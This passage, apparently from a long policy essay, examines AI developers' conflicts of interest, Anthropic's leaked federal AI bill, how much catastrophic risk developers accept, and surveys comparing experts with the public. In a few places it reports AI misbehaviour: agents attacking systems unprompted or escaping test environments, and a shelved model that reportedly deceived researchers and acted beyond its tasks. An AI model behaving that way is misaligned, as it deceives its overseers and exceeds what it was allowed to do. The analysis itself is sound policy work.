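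Anthropic's record on SB 1047 is harder to judge. Amodei gave his own account in December 2026, reported in 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese news report. He thought the governor would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral, so he drafted several alternative versions himself, wrote most of a letter proposing amendments, and called the governor. The amendments made the bill less strict, and the governor vetoed it anyway. Amodei could have been trying to rescue the bill, weaken it, or both.

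A better test came on 16 October 2026, when Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court.

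In effect, a company is proposing the risk tolerance that the government would apply to it. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported that critics complained the draft would let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts. The word "imminent" may matter more than the number 50. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths, but a judge could easily decide that the attack was not imminent.

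Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the thresholds came directly from California law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The figures do match, but California's SB 53 uses them to define the catastrophic risks that large developers must assess and report, while Anthropic's draft would have used them to limit when the government may stop a release. A high threshold in the federal bill would therefore have reduced protection, not just paperwork as it does in California.

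In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) compared Anthropic's draft bill with the original FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House had introduced in July. He found Anthropic's version better on company security and on the dangers of automated AI research, but much weaker overall. It set no standards for outside evaluators, who could certify themselves. It also required the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

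Anthropic had a respectable reason for wanting a court involved. In June the Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw two models without publishing any reasons, and an official with that power could use it to punish a company for its politics. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model needs protection from abuse. That is a fair argument for review by a judge, but it doesn't explain why the clause should let the judge hear about only one side of the harm, which a company's commercial interest explains quite well.

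The company's public position six weeks later was considerably stricter than its draft.

| Question | Draft bill, October 2026 | Amodei's proposals, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May states pass stricter laws? | Not on disclosure, outside evaluation or incident reporting | Yes, in most areas |
| Who checks the models? | Evaluators who register without a licence | Auditors, and evaluators working inside the companies |
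| Is there a limit on pace? | No | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps develop the next |

The change may have been genuine, since Cimino had already said that the ideas about pace were too new to put into the draft. But Amodei published the stricter version after the leak and the criticism, so we can't tell from it what Anthropic would have asked for if the draft had stayed secret.

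The company has also described the draft inconsistently. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying in October that it represented "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". In December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Amodei called it something short of a formal bill and said he had not read it. He also admitted mistakes. If his account is right, the draft is weaker evidence of his own intentions, but it is still evidence of what the company was asking Congress for.

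### Amodei and Sacks on regulatory capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026 before the leak, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and because a group of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems without being asked to. He feared that a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. His second essay, published in November, outlined a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block dangerous training or releases.

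David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". Economists use that term when an industry bends regulation to serve itself instead of the public. His main argument, which VandeHei and Allen quote, is that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that businesses making small custom models cannot.

The arithmetic supports his argument if the same rules apply to everyone. Suppose testing and audits cost $50 million a year. A developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $100 million would spend half of its revenue. But a law can exempt the start-up. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In a post archived by The Code, Amodei appears to have written that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier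 companies and help small ones, and Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly stressed the need to spare smaller companies. An exemption also carries a risk, because users can download some small models and remove their safeguards.

Two other points favour Sacks. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares while telling investors about a $30 trillion market. A rule that makes every company wait 90 days tends to keep the leader in front. Amodei himself wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant to reassure, but this also implies that his company would lose less under the plan than by slowing down alone.

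Open models raise a similar suspicion. The Washington Examiner op-ed *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to a drug company designing an approval process so expensive that cheap copies never reach the market. Developers who publish their models for anyone to download may find it harder to pass a safety test, because they can't monitor users or withdraw a model later. Even a neutral test could therefore hurt Anthropic's open rivals most. But if those models are harder to control, a test that ignored the difference would measure safety less accurately.

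Sacks has also asked why companies need the government's permission to slow down, and Bolt (2026) enthusiastically took up this argument in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by six weeks without waiting for a law, so Sacks was partly right. But a company that stops alone may lose its customers to a less careful one, and competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may break antitrust law. Wanting a rule that binds everyone is therefore consistent with sincere concern as well as with self-interest.

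The leaked draft fits Sacks's theory badly. A company trying to burden its rivals with regulation would have asked for expensive licences and demanding audits. Anthropic's draft let evaluators register without a licence, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The draft is better evidence of a different kind of capture, in which a company supports weak rules to prevent strong ones. Hashim thinks the draft might have done this by overriding state laws and leaving Commerce no power to tighten the standards later.

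Sacks has interests of his own. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, says that he has extensive investments in AI and has steered policy to the industry's benefit. Strict regulation could reduce the value of those investments. Even so, his argument about fixed costs is sound for some laws, though not for those that exempt small companies.

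### What funding does to research

Medicine has much better evidence on how interests affect experts, because researchers there can compare hundreds of studies of the same question. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on whether second-hand smoke is harmful. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with other studies.

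| Research | Outcome measured | With industry ties | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-hand smoke, 106 reviews | Concluded that it was not harmful | 94% | 13% |
| Drugs and devices | Favourable results | 1.27 times as often | – |
| Drugs and devices | Favourable conclusions | 1.34 times as often | – |

If 50 of 100 independent trials favoured a drug, the Cochrane figure implies that about 64 of 100 company-sponsored trials would. That bias is serious but far smaller than the one in the tobacco reviews. One likely reason is that a drug trial follows a written plan and counts outcomes such as deaths, while a reviewer has to decide which studies to believe. Assessments of catastrophic AI risk leave at least as much room for judgment as the tobacco reviews did.

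These comparisons do not show that money changed anybody's mind. Tobacco companies could have hired scientists who already doubted the danger, and drug companies may invest in the drugs most likely to work. This distinction matters less to a regulator than it might seem, because if a company picks the experts who testify, the panel will be biased even if every member is honest.

Industry-sponsored drug trials generally scored no worse on standard measures of quality. Some of the bias probably comes from what companies choose to compare and publish. Erick Turner and colleagues showed this in 2008 with 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency judged 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made the results look positive. A doctor who read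 every published article would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%.

AI companies can select results in the same way. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study of a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models before one release. If 27 equally good models get scores that differ only by luck, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations above their true level. A developer could also run a safety test many times and publish the most reassuring result.

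There is less research on whether company money changes what AI researchers find. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in 2023 that about 70% of new American AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author rose from 22% to 38% between 2000 and 2020. These figures don't measure how far the field's dependence on companies distorts its conclusions. Someone could measure that by giving company-funded and independent researchers the same test results for a model and asking each group how dangerous the model was.

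### How to weigh an interested witness

A regulator can give some weight to statements from experts with interests at stake. The more likely an expert would have been to make a statement even if it were false, the less it should change the regulator's mind.

In an invented example, she thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous and asks one witness. She knows how often each kind of witness gives a warning.

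| Witness | Warns if the model is dangerous | Warns if it is safe | Her estimate after a warning | Her estimate after reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
| Profits if the model is released | 20% | 5% | 50% | 17% |
| Benefits from public alarm | 95% | 60% | 28% | 3% |

Reassurance from the witness who profits from a release barely changes her estimate, because that witness would probably have given it anyway. A warning from the same person raises it from 20% to 50%. Lawyers treat statements against interest as more credible for much the same reason. If a witness benefits from alarm, she should give more weight to reassurance than to warnings.

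It is often unclear whether a warning from an AI company counts as a statement against interest. In June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI had gone from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The claim supports his call for faster regulation, but it could also serve as advertising. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would call the essay a marketing ploy. In the example, a company whose warnings help sell its products belongs partly in the bottom row.

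The content of a warning helps to separate the two. Saying that a model can break into computer systems advertises its abilities, but admitting that it did so after being told not to makes it much harder to sell to customers such as banks. A regulator should therefore give more weight to a company's reports that it has lost control of a model than to its claims about how powerful the model is. Specific facts also deserve more weight than general confessions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in January Amodei listed AI companies among the main sources of risk. That was unusual for a chief executive, but it named no particular fault at Anthropic and probably did the company little harm.

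Agreement is more convincing when it comes from people whose interests conflict. On 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for limits, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed a proposal for a global pact on keeping AI under human control. These companies compete for customers, so they wouldn't help one another without a reason. But they all benefit from rules that keep newcomers out, and that could be the reason. It would be more convincing if a start-up that publishes open models, and expects to lose business under the rules, agreed about the danger.

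People who have left a company can speak more freely than its staff. In September 2024 William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had repeatedly put releasing products ahead of careful testing. But former staff may hold a grudge or be promoting a new employer. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". Also, if 5 people out of 500 resign over safety, they are probably among the most worried, so their statements are weak evidence of what the other 495 think.

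Silence from former staff may be even weaker evidence of safety. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that they risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused. OpenAI then dropped the practice, but before that a regulator who found their silence reassuring could have been badly misled.

Open data reduces the need to judge anyone's motives. If a company publishes its test questions, the model's answers and the number of times it ran the test, a critic can repeat the work. Some material can't be public; a full record of a biological weapons test, for example, might help an attacker. Outside evaluators can examine that material privately, as long as they are free to report what they find.

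### Disclosure, recusal and independent evaluators

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Congress could ask every witness on AI to list shares, employers and major donors, which would take a few minutes. But disclosure may not work very well on its own. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers helped other people guess the value of coins in a jar and earned more if the guesses were too high. When the advisers had to disclose this, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24. They may have felt that exaggerating was acceptable once the listener had been warned, and the listeners did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. A regulator who learns of a conflict still needs some other way to check the claim.

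In 2006 Peter Lurie and colleagues studied the committees of outside experts that advise the FDA on drugs. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict of interest, but only 1% of members stepped aside. Excluding the people with conflicts would have made most votes somewhat less favourable to the drug under review, but would not have reversed any majority. This suggests the FDA could have managed without them. Excluding conflicted experts may be harder in AI, because only staff at a few companies have worked closely with the most capable unreleased models.

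Evaluators can supply some of that knowledge if they are really independent of the developers. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that food and drug regulators long ago stopped letting manufacturers be the sole judges of their products' safety. It adds that joint industry bodies are hard to call independent while the leading developers provide nearly all their funding.

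Anthropic's draft tried to deal with this by letting companies pay evaluators only if the payment did not depend on the result. Evidence from India suggests this is not enough. Factories in Gujarat used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) found that those auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, while independent checks found that 59% did. An auditor who wanted to be hired again had a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee was fixed. The researchers then assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to wrongly report that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

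A government could copy this for AI by collecting a fee from each developer and choosing the evaluators itself. It would also need to stop evaluators from taking jobs at the companies they had just assessed. Because AI companies pay extremely well, that rule might drive some people out of evaluation work, where good people are already scarce.

Whistleblower protection, which stops employers from punishing staff who report dangers, helps reveal facts that an evaluator never sees. SB 53 already protects some AI workers who report catastrophic risks. Such laws do less for someone whose wealth is mostly in company shares, because a truthful report might lower their value even if nobody punishes her. Paying for accurate reports, as American financial regulators do, could offset part of that loss, but it would also give people a reason to exaggerate.

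Regulators would miss important safety information if they excluded every expert with a conflict of interest. VandeHei and Allen describe reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Outsiders could hardly have learned this without listening to people those companies pay. But inside knowledge helps only with estimating risk, and further testing can't expose a biased judgment about how much risk to tolerate. A company engineer could therefore tell the regulator what the model can do, answer questions from an evaluator with the same access to it, and leave before anyone discusses how much risk to allow.

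## Developers who accept risk on behalf of everyone

An engineer could give a regulator an honest estimate of a model's risk and still recommend a release that most people would refuse. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Company A believes the chance is 0.5% and would stop at 1%. Company B believes it is 10% and would stop at 25%. Both go ahead. Independent evaluators could stop Company A by correcting its estimate, but that wouldn't stop Company B, which already agrees with them and will accept more risk.

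Some of the best-known people in AI sound more like Company B. They openly say the danger is high while their companies keep building AI.

### The chances that insiders give

| Person | Date | Chance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI (now SpaceXAI) | October 2024 | "could be 10% to 20%" | AI "goes bad" |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
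| Evan Hubinger, safety researcher at Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |
| Elon Musk | September 2026 | About 10% | A bad outcome, against 90% for a good one |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 | October 2026 | 10% to 20% | AI causes human extinction in the coming decades |

Musk gave the 2024 range while he was raising billions of dollars for xAI (Fortune, 2024). His newer figure comes from an interview with a Chinese broadcaster, according to the Russian news report *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (Life.ru, 2026). Amodei was asked about AI destroying humanity, but *Amodei on AI* (Axios, 2025) quotes him as saying that he hates the term "p(doom)", and his own wording is much broader. It could cover a dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power forever. Hubinger may therefore be more pessimistic than Amodei, despite giving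 a lower number.

Nobody calculated these figures. Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that people who estimate such probabilities are "really just making a wild guess" (Scribner, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, complained that Hinton's number had no basis in science. Hinton replied that he only wanted people to see that the danger was serious, not to make a forecast (凤凰网, *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, 2026). He said nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of overturning. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist and columnist Tim Harford mocks the whole practice as making up a number.

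A developer who sincerely thinks the chance of disaster may be as high as 10% and keeps building is accepting that chance, even if the figure is a guess. This doesn't apply to Hinton, who no longer builds AI for a company. It's less clear whether it applies to Hubinger, who might believe that his safety work lowers the risk.

### The highest acceptable chance of disaster

Two people who agree on the chance of disaster, p, can still make opposite decisions about building a system if they value the outcomes differently. Compared with never building it, let B be how much better success would be for a given person, and L how much worse disaster would be. Going ahead is then worth (1 − p) × B − p × L on average, which is more than zero when p is below B/(B + L). That threshold is the highest chance of disaster the person should accept.

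| | Developer | Bus driver |
|---|---|---|
| Value of success (B) | 10 | 1 |
| Cost of disaster (L) | 30 | 99 |
| Highest acceptable chance | 10 ÷ 40 = 25% | 1 ÷ 100 = 1% |
| Average result at a 10% chance | 9 − 3 = +6 | 0.9 − 9.9 = −9 |
| Decision | Go ahead | Refuse |

The limit depends only on the ratio of how bad disaster is to how good success is, so the units don't matter. The ratio is 3 for the developer and 99 for the bus driver. The risk someone would accept also shows how they weigh the two outcomes. Someone who would rather build at a 10% chance of disaster than never build is treating disaster as at most 9 times as bad as success is good. At Amodei's 25%, the ratio is at most 3.

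Amodei would probably object to this use of his 25% figure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster". He thinks the risk depends on how carefully companies build the technology and how well societies govern it, so his figure may partly express doubt that they will do either well.

The test for going ahead is stricter if waiting could lower the risk. Suppose a year of safety work would cut the chance of disaster from 10% to 5%. Going ahead after that year would be worth 9.5 − 1.5 = 8 to the developer, compared with 6 today. He should therefore wait unless the delay itself reduces his payoff by more than 2, a fifth of what he hopes to gain. A risk below his 25% limit only means that building now is better than never building. The bus driver would still refuse at 5%, since her average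 result would be −4.

The rule omits important considerations because it allows only two outcomes and assumes that people weigh a loss strictly by its probability. Someone more cautious than that about irreversible losses would have a lower limit.

### Why developers might accept more risk

The most obvious explanation is that developers stand to gain more. Elon Musk briefly became the world's first trillionaire in June 2026, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, so another billion dollars would hardly change his life. A young engineer whose shares would pay for a house may have more to gain. Other rewards, such as satisfying one's curiosity, are not financial and do not benefit people who don't share that curiosity. In July 2025 Musk said that even if AI turned out badly, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

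Many developers also expect enormous benefits. Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI could greatly speed up biology and brain research, make countries richer and help keep the peace. Musk predicts an age in which anyone can have anything they can think of, though The Economist remarked that his optimism "conveniently serves his own interests". If Musk persuaded the bus driver that success would be 33 times as good as she had supposed, her limit would rise from 1% to 25%, even though she feared disaster just as much as before. A developer's apparent appetite for risk may therefore be a forecast about benefits, which economists and doctors can examine like any other forecast.

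Companies may also end up with risk-takers because of who applies and who stays. Suppose 1,000 engineers all put the chance of disaster at 10%, but half would tolerate only 1% and the other half 20%. If they all act on their beliefs, only the more tolerant 500 will take jobs at a frontier developer, and a survey of its staff will find that everyone thinks the risk is worth taking. Resignations like Jacob Coxon's also leave behind a more risk-tolerant staff. But some people join a developer hoping to make it safer, which can have the opposite effect.

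Competition could lead a company to build even if its staff had the same values as the bus driver. Suppose one company's withdrawal would lower the world's chance of disaster only from 10% to 9.9%, because its rivals would carry on. With L at 99, withdrawing would prevent an average loss of about 0.1, so the company's owners will take part if they would gain more than that. Five companies could all reason this way and together run a risk that each of them would vote to stop. A company's decision to keep building is therefore weak evidence that its leaders enjoy taking risks.

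### What researchers know about the people who build AI

Nobody appears to have published a survey comparing frontier AI developers' staff with the general public on whether they would accept a given probability of catastrophe. Claims about how much risk AI engineers would accept therefore rest mostly on interviews with a few famous executives, whose tolerance for risk may be very different from their employees'.

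The closest evidence comes from *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which asked AI researchers and members of the public about a different subject, AI that might have experiences of its own. The table shows average answers on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

| Developers should... | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| never build such AI | −0.70 | 0.20 |
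| actively try to avoid building it | −0.38 | 0.37 |
| actively try to build it | 0.06 | −0.35 |
| introduce safeguards now | 0.79 | 1.43 |

The researchers were less cautious on all four questions, though on average they still favoured safeguards. About 250 researchers and 360 members of the public answered each question, so gaps of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. But the survey was not about extinction. The researchers might also have thought that such AI was further off or less harmful, in which case the gaps could reflect a lower estimate of the risk rather than a greater tolerance for it. And AI researchers do not necessarily work for frontier developers.

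Some people point instead to the demographics of the field. The World Economic Forum reported in 2018 that women made up 22% of AI professionals, and studies in many countries have found that men tend to see less danger in technology. In 1994 James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz found that white American men rated a range of hazards as less risky than other Americans did. Most of the gap came from the roughly 30% of white men who gave very low ratings. But participants rated how large the risks were, not how much risk they would accept, and many AI researchers in the United States grew up in China or India, so it is hard to say what the result implies about a company's risk tolerance.

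Research on entrepreneurs is not much more helpful. In 2001 Wayne Stewart and Philip Roth combined earlier studies and concluded that entrepreneurs were more willing to take risks than managers, especially if they wanted their businesses to grow quickly. John Miner and Nambury Raju disputed this in 2004 with studies that used other measures. In any case, somebody who would risk her savings on a start-up might be very reluctant to risk other people's lives.

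Researchers could easily test whether developers' staff and the public differ in the risks they would accept. They could ask both groups whether they would switch on a system with a 5% chance of killing everyone and a 95% chance of curing most cancers, if no rival could build it. Since the scenario fixes the probability, the benefits and the competition, any difference between the groups' answers would mostly reflect values. The survey would have to be anonymous, because staff might otherwise give the answer that made their employer look good.

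### The unilateralist's curse

A large group of developers creates a danger even if none of them is unusually tolerant of risk. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When several people can each take a step that affects everyone, the step happens if any one of them judges it acceptable. That person will usually be the one whose judgment errs most toward optimism.

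Suppose that training a certain system would be a mistake, and that five developers each have a 20% chance of wrongly judging it acceptable. If their judgments are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67%. With ten developers, it is 89%. Each additional developer raises the chance, even if all of them are careful and well-meaning.

Real judgments are not independent. If all five developers relied on the same flawed test, they would all make the same mistake, and the chance that any of them made it would be only 20%. Competition raises the chance, because a company that sees a rival take the step has a new reason to follow.

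The same problem arises when developers' values differ. Suppose five developers agree that the chance of disaster is 10%, but the highest chances they would accept are 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 25%. Four hold back and one goes ahead, so everyone in the world faces a 10% risk. The most tolerant developer has in effect set the limit for everyone else.

Bostrom and his co-authors propose that people in this position should be more willing to conform to the rest of the group. If the five developers went ahead only when at least three of them approved, the chance of the mistake in the 20% example would fall from 67% to about 6%. Requiring unanimous approval would reduce it further, but could also block good steps. If each developer had a 20% chance of wrongly objecting to a good step, at least one would block it 67% of the time.

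A developer can apply some of this advice alone. If four competent rivals haven't taken a step, she should find out whether they chose not to or hadn't got that far. If they chose not to, she should ask what they know that she doesn't. Musk has proposed that leading companies inspect one another's models for a week or two before release and report any dangers to governments. These inspections would reveal when a company had underestimated the risk, but a company that had already admitted the risk and accepted it could still go ahead.

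### Whether developers may make this choice

In July 2026 The Economist's editor asked Musk whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10–20% chance of killing him, and he said yes, according to the transcript *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). He is entitled to risk his own life on a rocket whose passengers have all chosen to board, but an AI catastrophe would also kill people who had refused the risk.

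Even developers who estimate the risk honestly, without bias or greed, and think the gamble worthwhile may have no right to take it for everyone else. Founding a successful company does not give them the consent of the people they endanger or authority from a fair public procedure.

These risks are also far higher than governments normally allow. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade is about 1% a year, roughly 100 times the British limit for nuclear plants.

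Developers' most common reply is that AI will advance whatever they do. In the same interview, Musk said, "You can just sort of be sad about it or join the club" (The News International, *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis*, 2026). Amodei argues more specifically that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

This reply can work. Suppose the chance of disaster is 12% if a careful developer stays out, and 10% if it joins and makes the industry safer. If the benefits are the same either way, everybody is better off when it joins, including the bus driver. But if its arrival speeds up the race, the chance might rise to 13%. Musk, for example, said that he helped create OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, that Anthropic then split off from OpenAI, and that all this accelerated AI, which he had not intended.

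Every developer can make the same claim about the others. If they are all sincere, they should welcome a rule that stops everyone at once. Musk said that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", so rivals cannot be his only reason for continuing. Amodei supports binding rules that would slow the leading companies, but thinks a general pause is undesirable as well as infeasible. Lifland argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that governments should pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. He would have research resume, as slowly as possible, only if China seemed determined to race regardless.

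Developers also cannot justify the risk by saying that success would benefit everyone, because they cannot guarantee that it would. Musk expects AI to make human work optional and suggests that governments may have to redistribute wealth to give people a "universal high income", but he cannot promise that they will. Even if the benefits did reach the bus driver, she had already considered them when she refused the risk, and expecting to benefit does not oblige anyone to accept the danger involved.

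The argument that delaying AI would let people die whom it could have saved is more serious, and it can be roughly quantified. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 6 million more deaths. That equals the expected deaths from a 0.075% chance of extinction, counting only the 8 billion people now alive. A year's delay would therefore save lives in expectation if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 1,300. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the threshold would be about 1 in 270.

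A developer who puts the risk at 10% can therefore use this argument only if he thinks a year of extra safety work would barely reduce that risk. Somebody who puts it at 1 in 10,000 could use the argument much more easily, because even removing the whole risk would not be worth a year's delay.

Finally, developers can say that elected governments know about their work and have not stopped it. This gives them some justification within their own country. A car maker does not normally need each pedestrian's permission to sell a legal car. But legislators have debated and set limits for cars, whereas no government has stated what chance of an AI catastrophe it will permit. Permission also means less if the company has lobbied to keep the rules weak, and one government's permission does not show that people in other countries consent.

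### What restraint reveals

Developers sometimes hold back a model over safety concerns. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, describes internal tests in which the model reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

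This is good evidence that OpenAI has a standard and will lose some sales to keep to it, but weaker evidence that the company has a low tolerance for catastrophe. Customers do not want a model that lies to them and opens applications without permission, so a company that cared only about profit might have shelved it too. The lost sales were also limited, because OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had released earlier the same month. Shelving a model that customers loved and that endangered only outsiders would have been much stronger evidence of a low tolerance for catastrophe.

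Anthropic's delay comes closer to that. Amodei said on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said it wanted better alignment and protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and that no incident had prompted the decision. By his account, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, it gave up half its lead. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) noted that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

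The effect on the world's risk may nevertheless be small. Anthropic delayed only one stage of work on one model, and its decision did not bind its rivals. Lifland, who calls Amodei's essay "a step in the right direction, but not far enough", thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. On that view, a six-week delay protects other people very little, even though it is a real sacrifice for the company. The delay could still help if other companies followed.

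Neither decision reveals the highest risk that the company would accept. A developer with a 25% limit would have good reason to wait a year if waiting halved the danger, and one with a 1% limit would have even more. Both might also announce the same six-week delay. Amodei has also written that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that building AI safely was possible. That commitment is weaker than it sounds, because building AI safely can be possible and still have a 25% chance of going wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

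A company could show how much risk it accepts on everyone's behalf by publishing the chance of catastrophe at which it would stop and explaining how it chose that figure. Developers' safety frameworks have generally not done this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer zero on whether it stated its risk tolerance in numbers, and zero on whether it consulted the public or regulators about what that tolerance should be.

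## When experts are more alarmed than the public

Most disputes about deferring to experts concern hazards that worry the public more than the experts, such as toxic waste dumps. With AI, some of the most frightening warnings come from the people who build it. If experts are more alarmed than the public, deferring to them leads to stricter rules, and a government that follows the public may do less. Whether they are depends on which experts we ask and what we ask them.

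### The same questions for experts and the public

The best comparison comes from *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). The Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions between August and October 2024. In the table, "highly concerned" means extremely or very concerned.

| | Public | AI experts |
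|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| Think AI is likely to cause major harm to humans | 35% | 20% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Think AI will harm elections over the next 20 years | 50% | 61% |
| Worry more that government will regulate too little than too much | About 60% | 56% |

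These experts were much less worried than the public about AI in general, but more pessimistic about elections. The two groups nearly agreed on regulation, so the experts' relative optimism did not mean they wanted lighter rules.

An "expert" here was anyone who had written or presented work for one of 21 AI conferences, some of them on business, policy or ethics, so many had probably never studied catastrophic risk. "Major harm to humans" could also mean anything from mass unemployment to extinction. Experts' views also varied by employer. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in industry and 59% of the public.

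*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, the May 2024 survey about AI that might have experiences of its own, also found more concern among the public than among AI researchers. 66% of the public wanted governments to regulate such AI immediately, compared with 41% of researchers. 59% of the public thought it would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI, compared with 46% of researchers.

Both comparisons predate the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke out of their test environments. Either group may have become more worried since.

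### American polls in autumn 2026

Several polls in September 2026 measured public concern about AI, but none asked experts the same questions. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on a poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. Neither result is a risk estimate, because one person may be "somewhat concerned" about a 1 in 1,000 chance and another about a 1 in 3 chance.

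In a CNN poll of 1,206 adults, 88% were more concerned than excited about AI surpassing human intelligence, according to the Korean news report *미국인 10명 중 9명 "AI, 기대보다 우려* (김, 2026). The difference between this figure and Pew's 51% may not reflect a large rise in alarm since 2024. The CNN answers add up to 100%, which suggests that respondents had no middle option, whereas 38% of Pew's respondents said they were equally concerned and excited. Pew also asked about AI in daily life, which is a less frightening subject than AI surpassing human intelligence.

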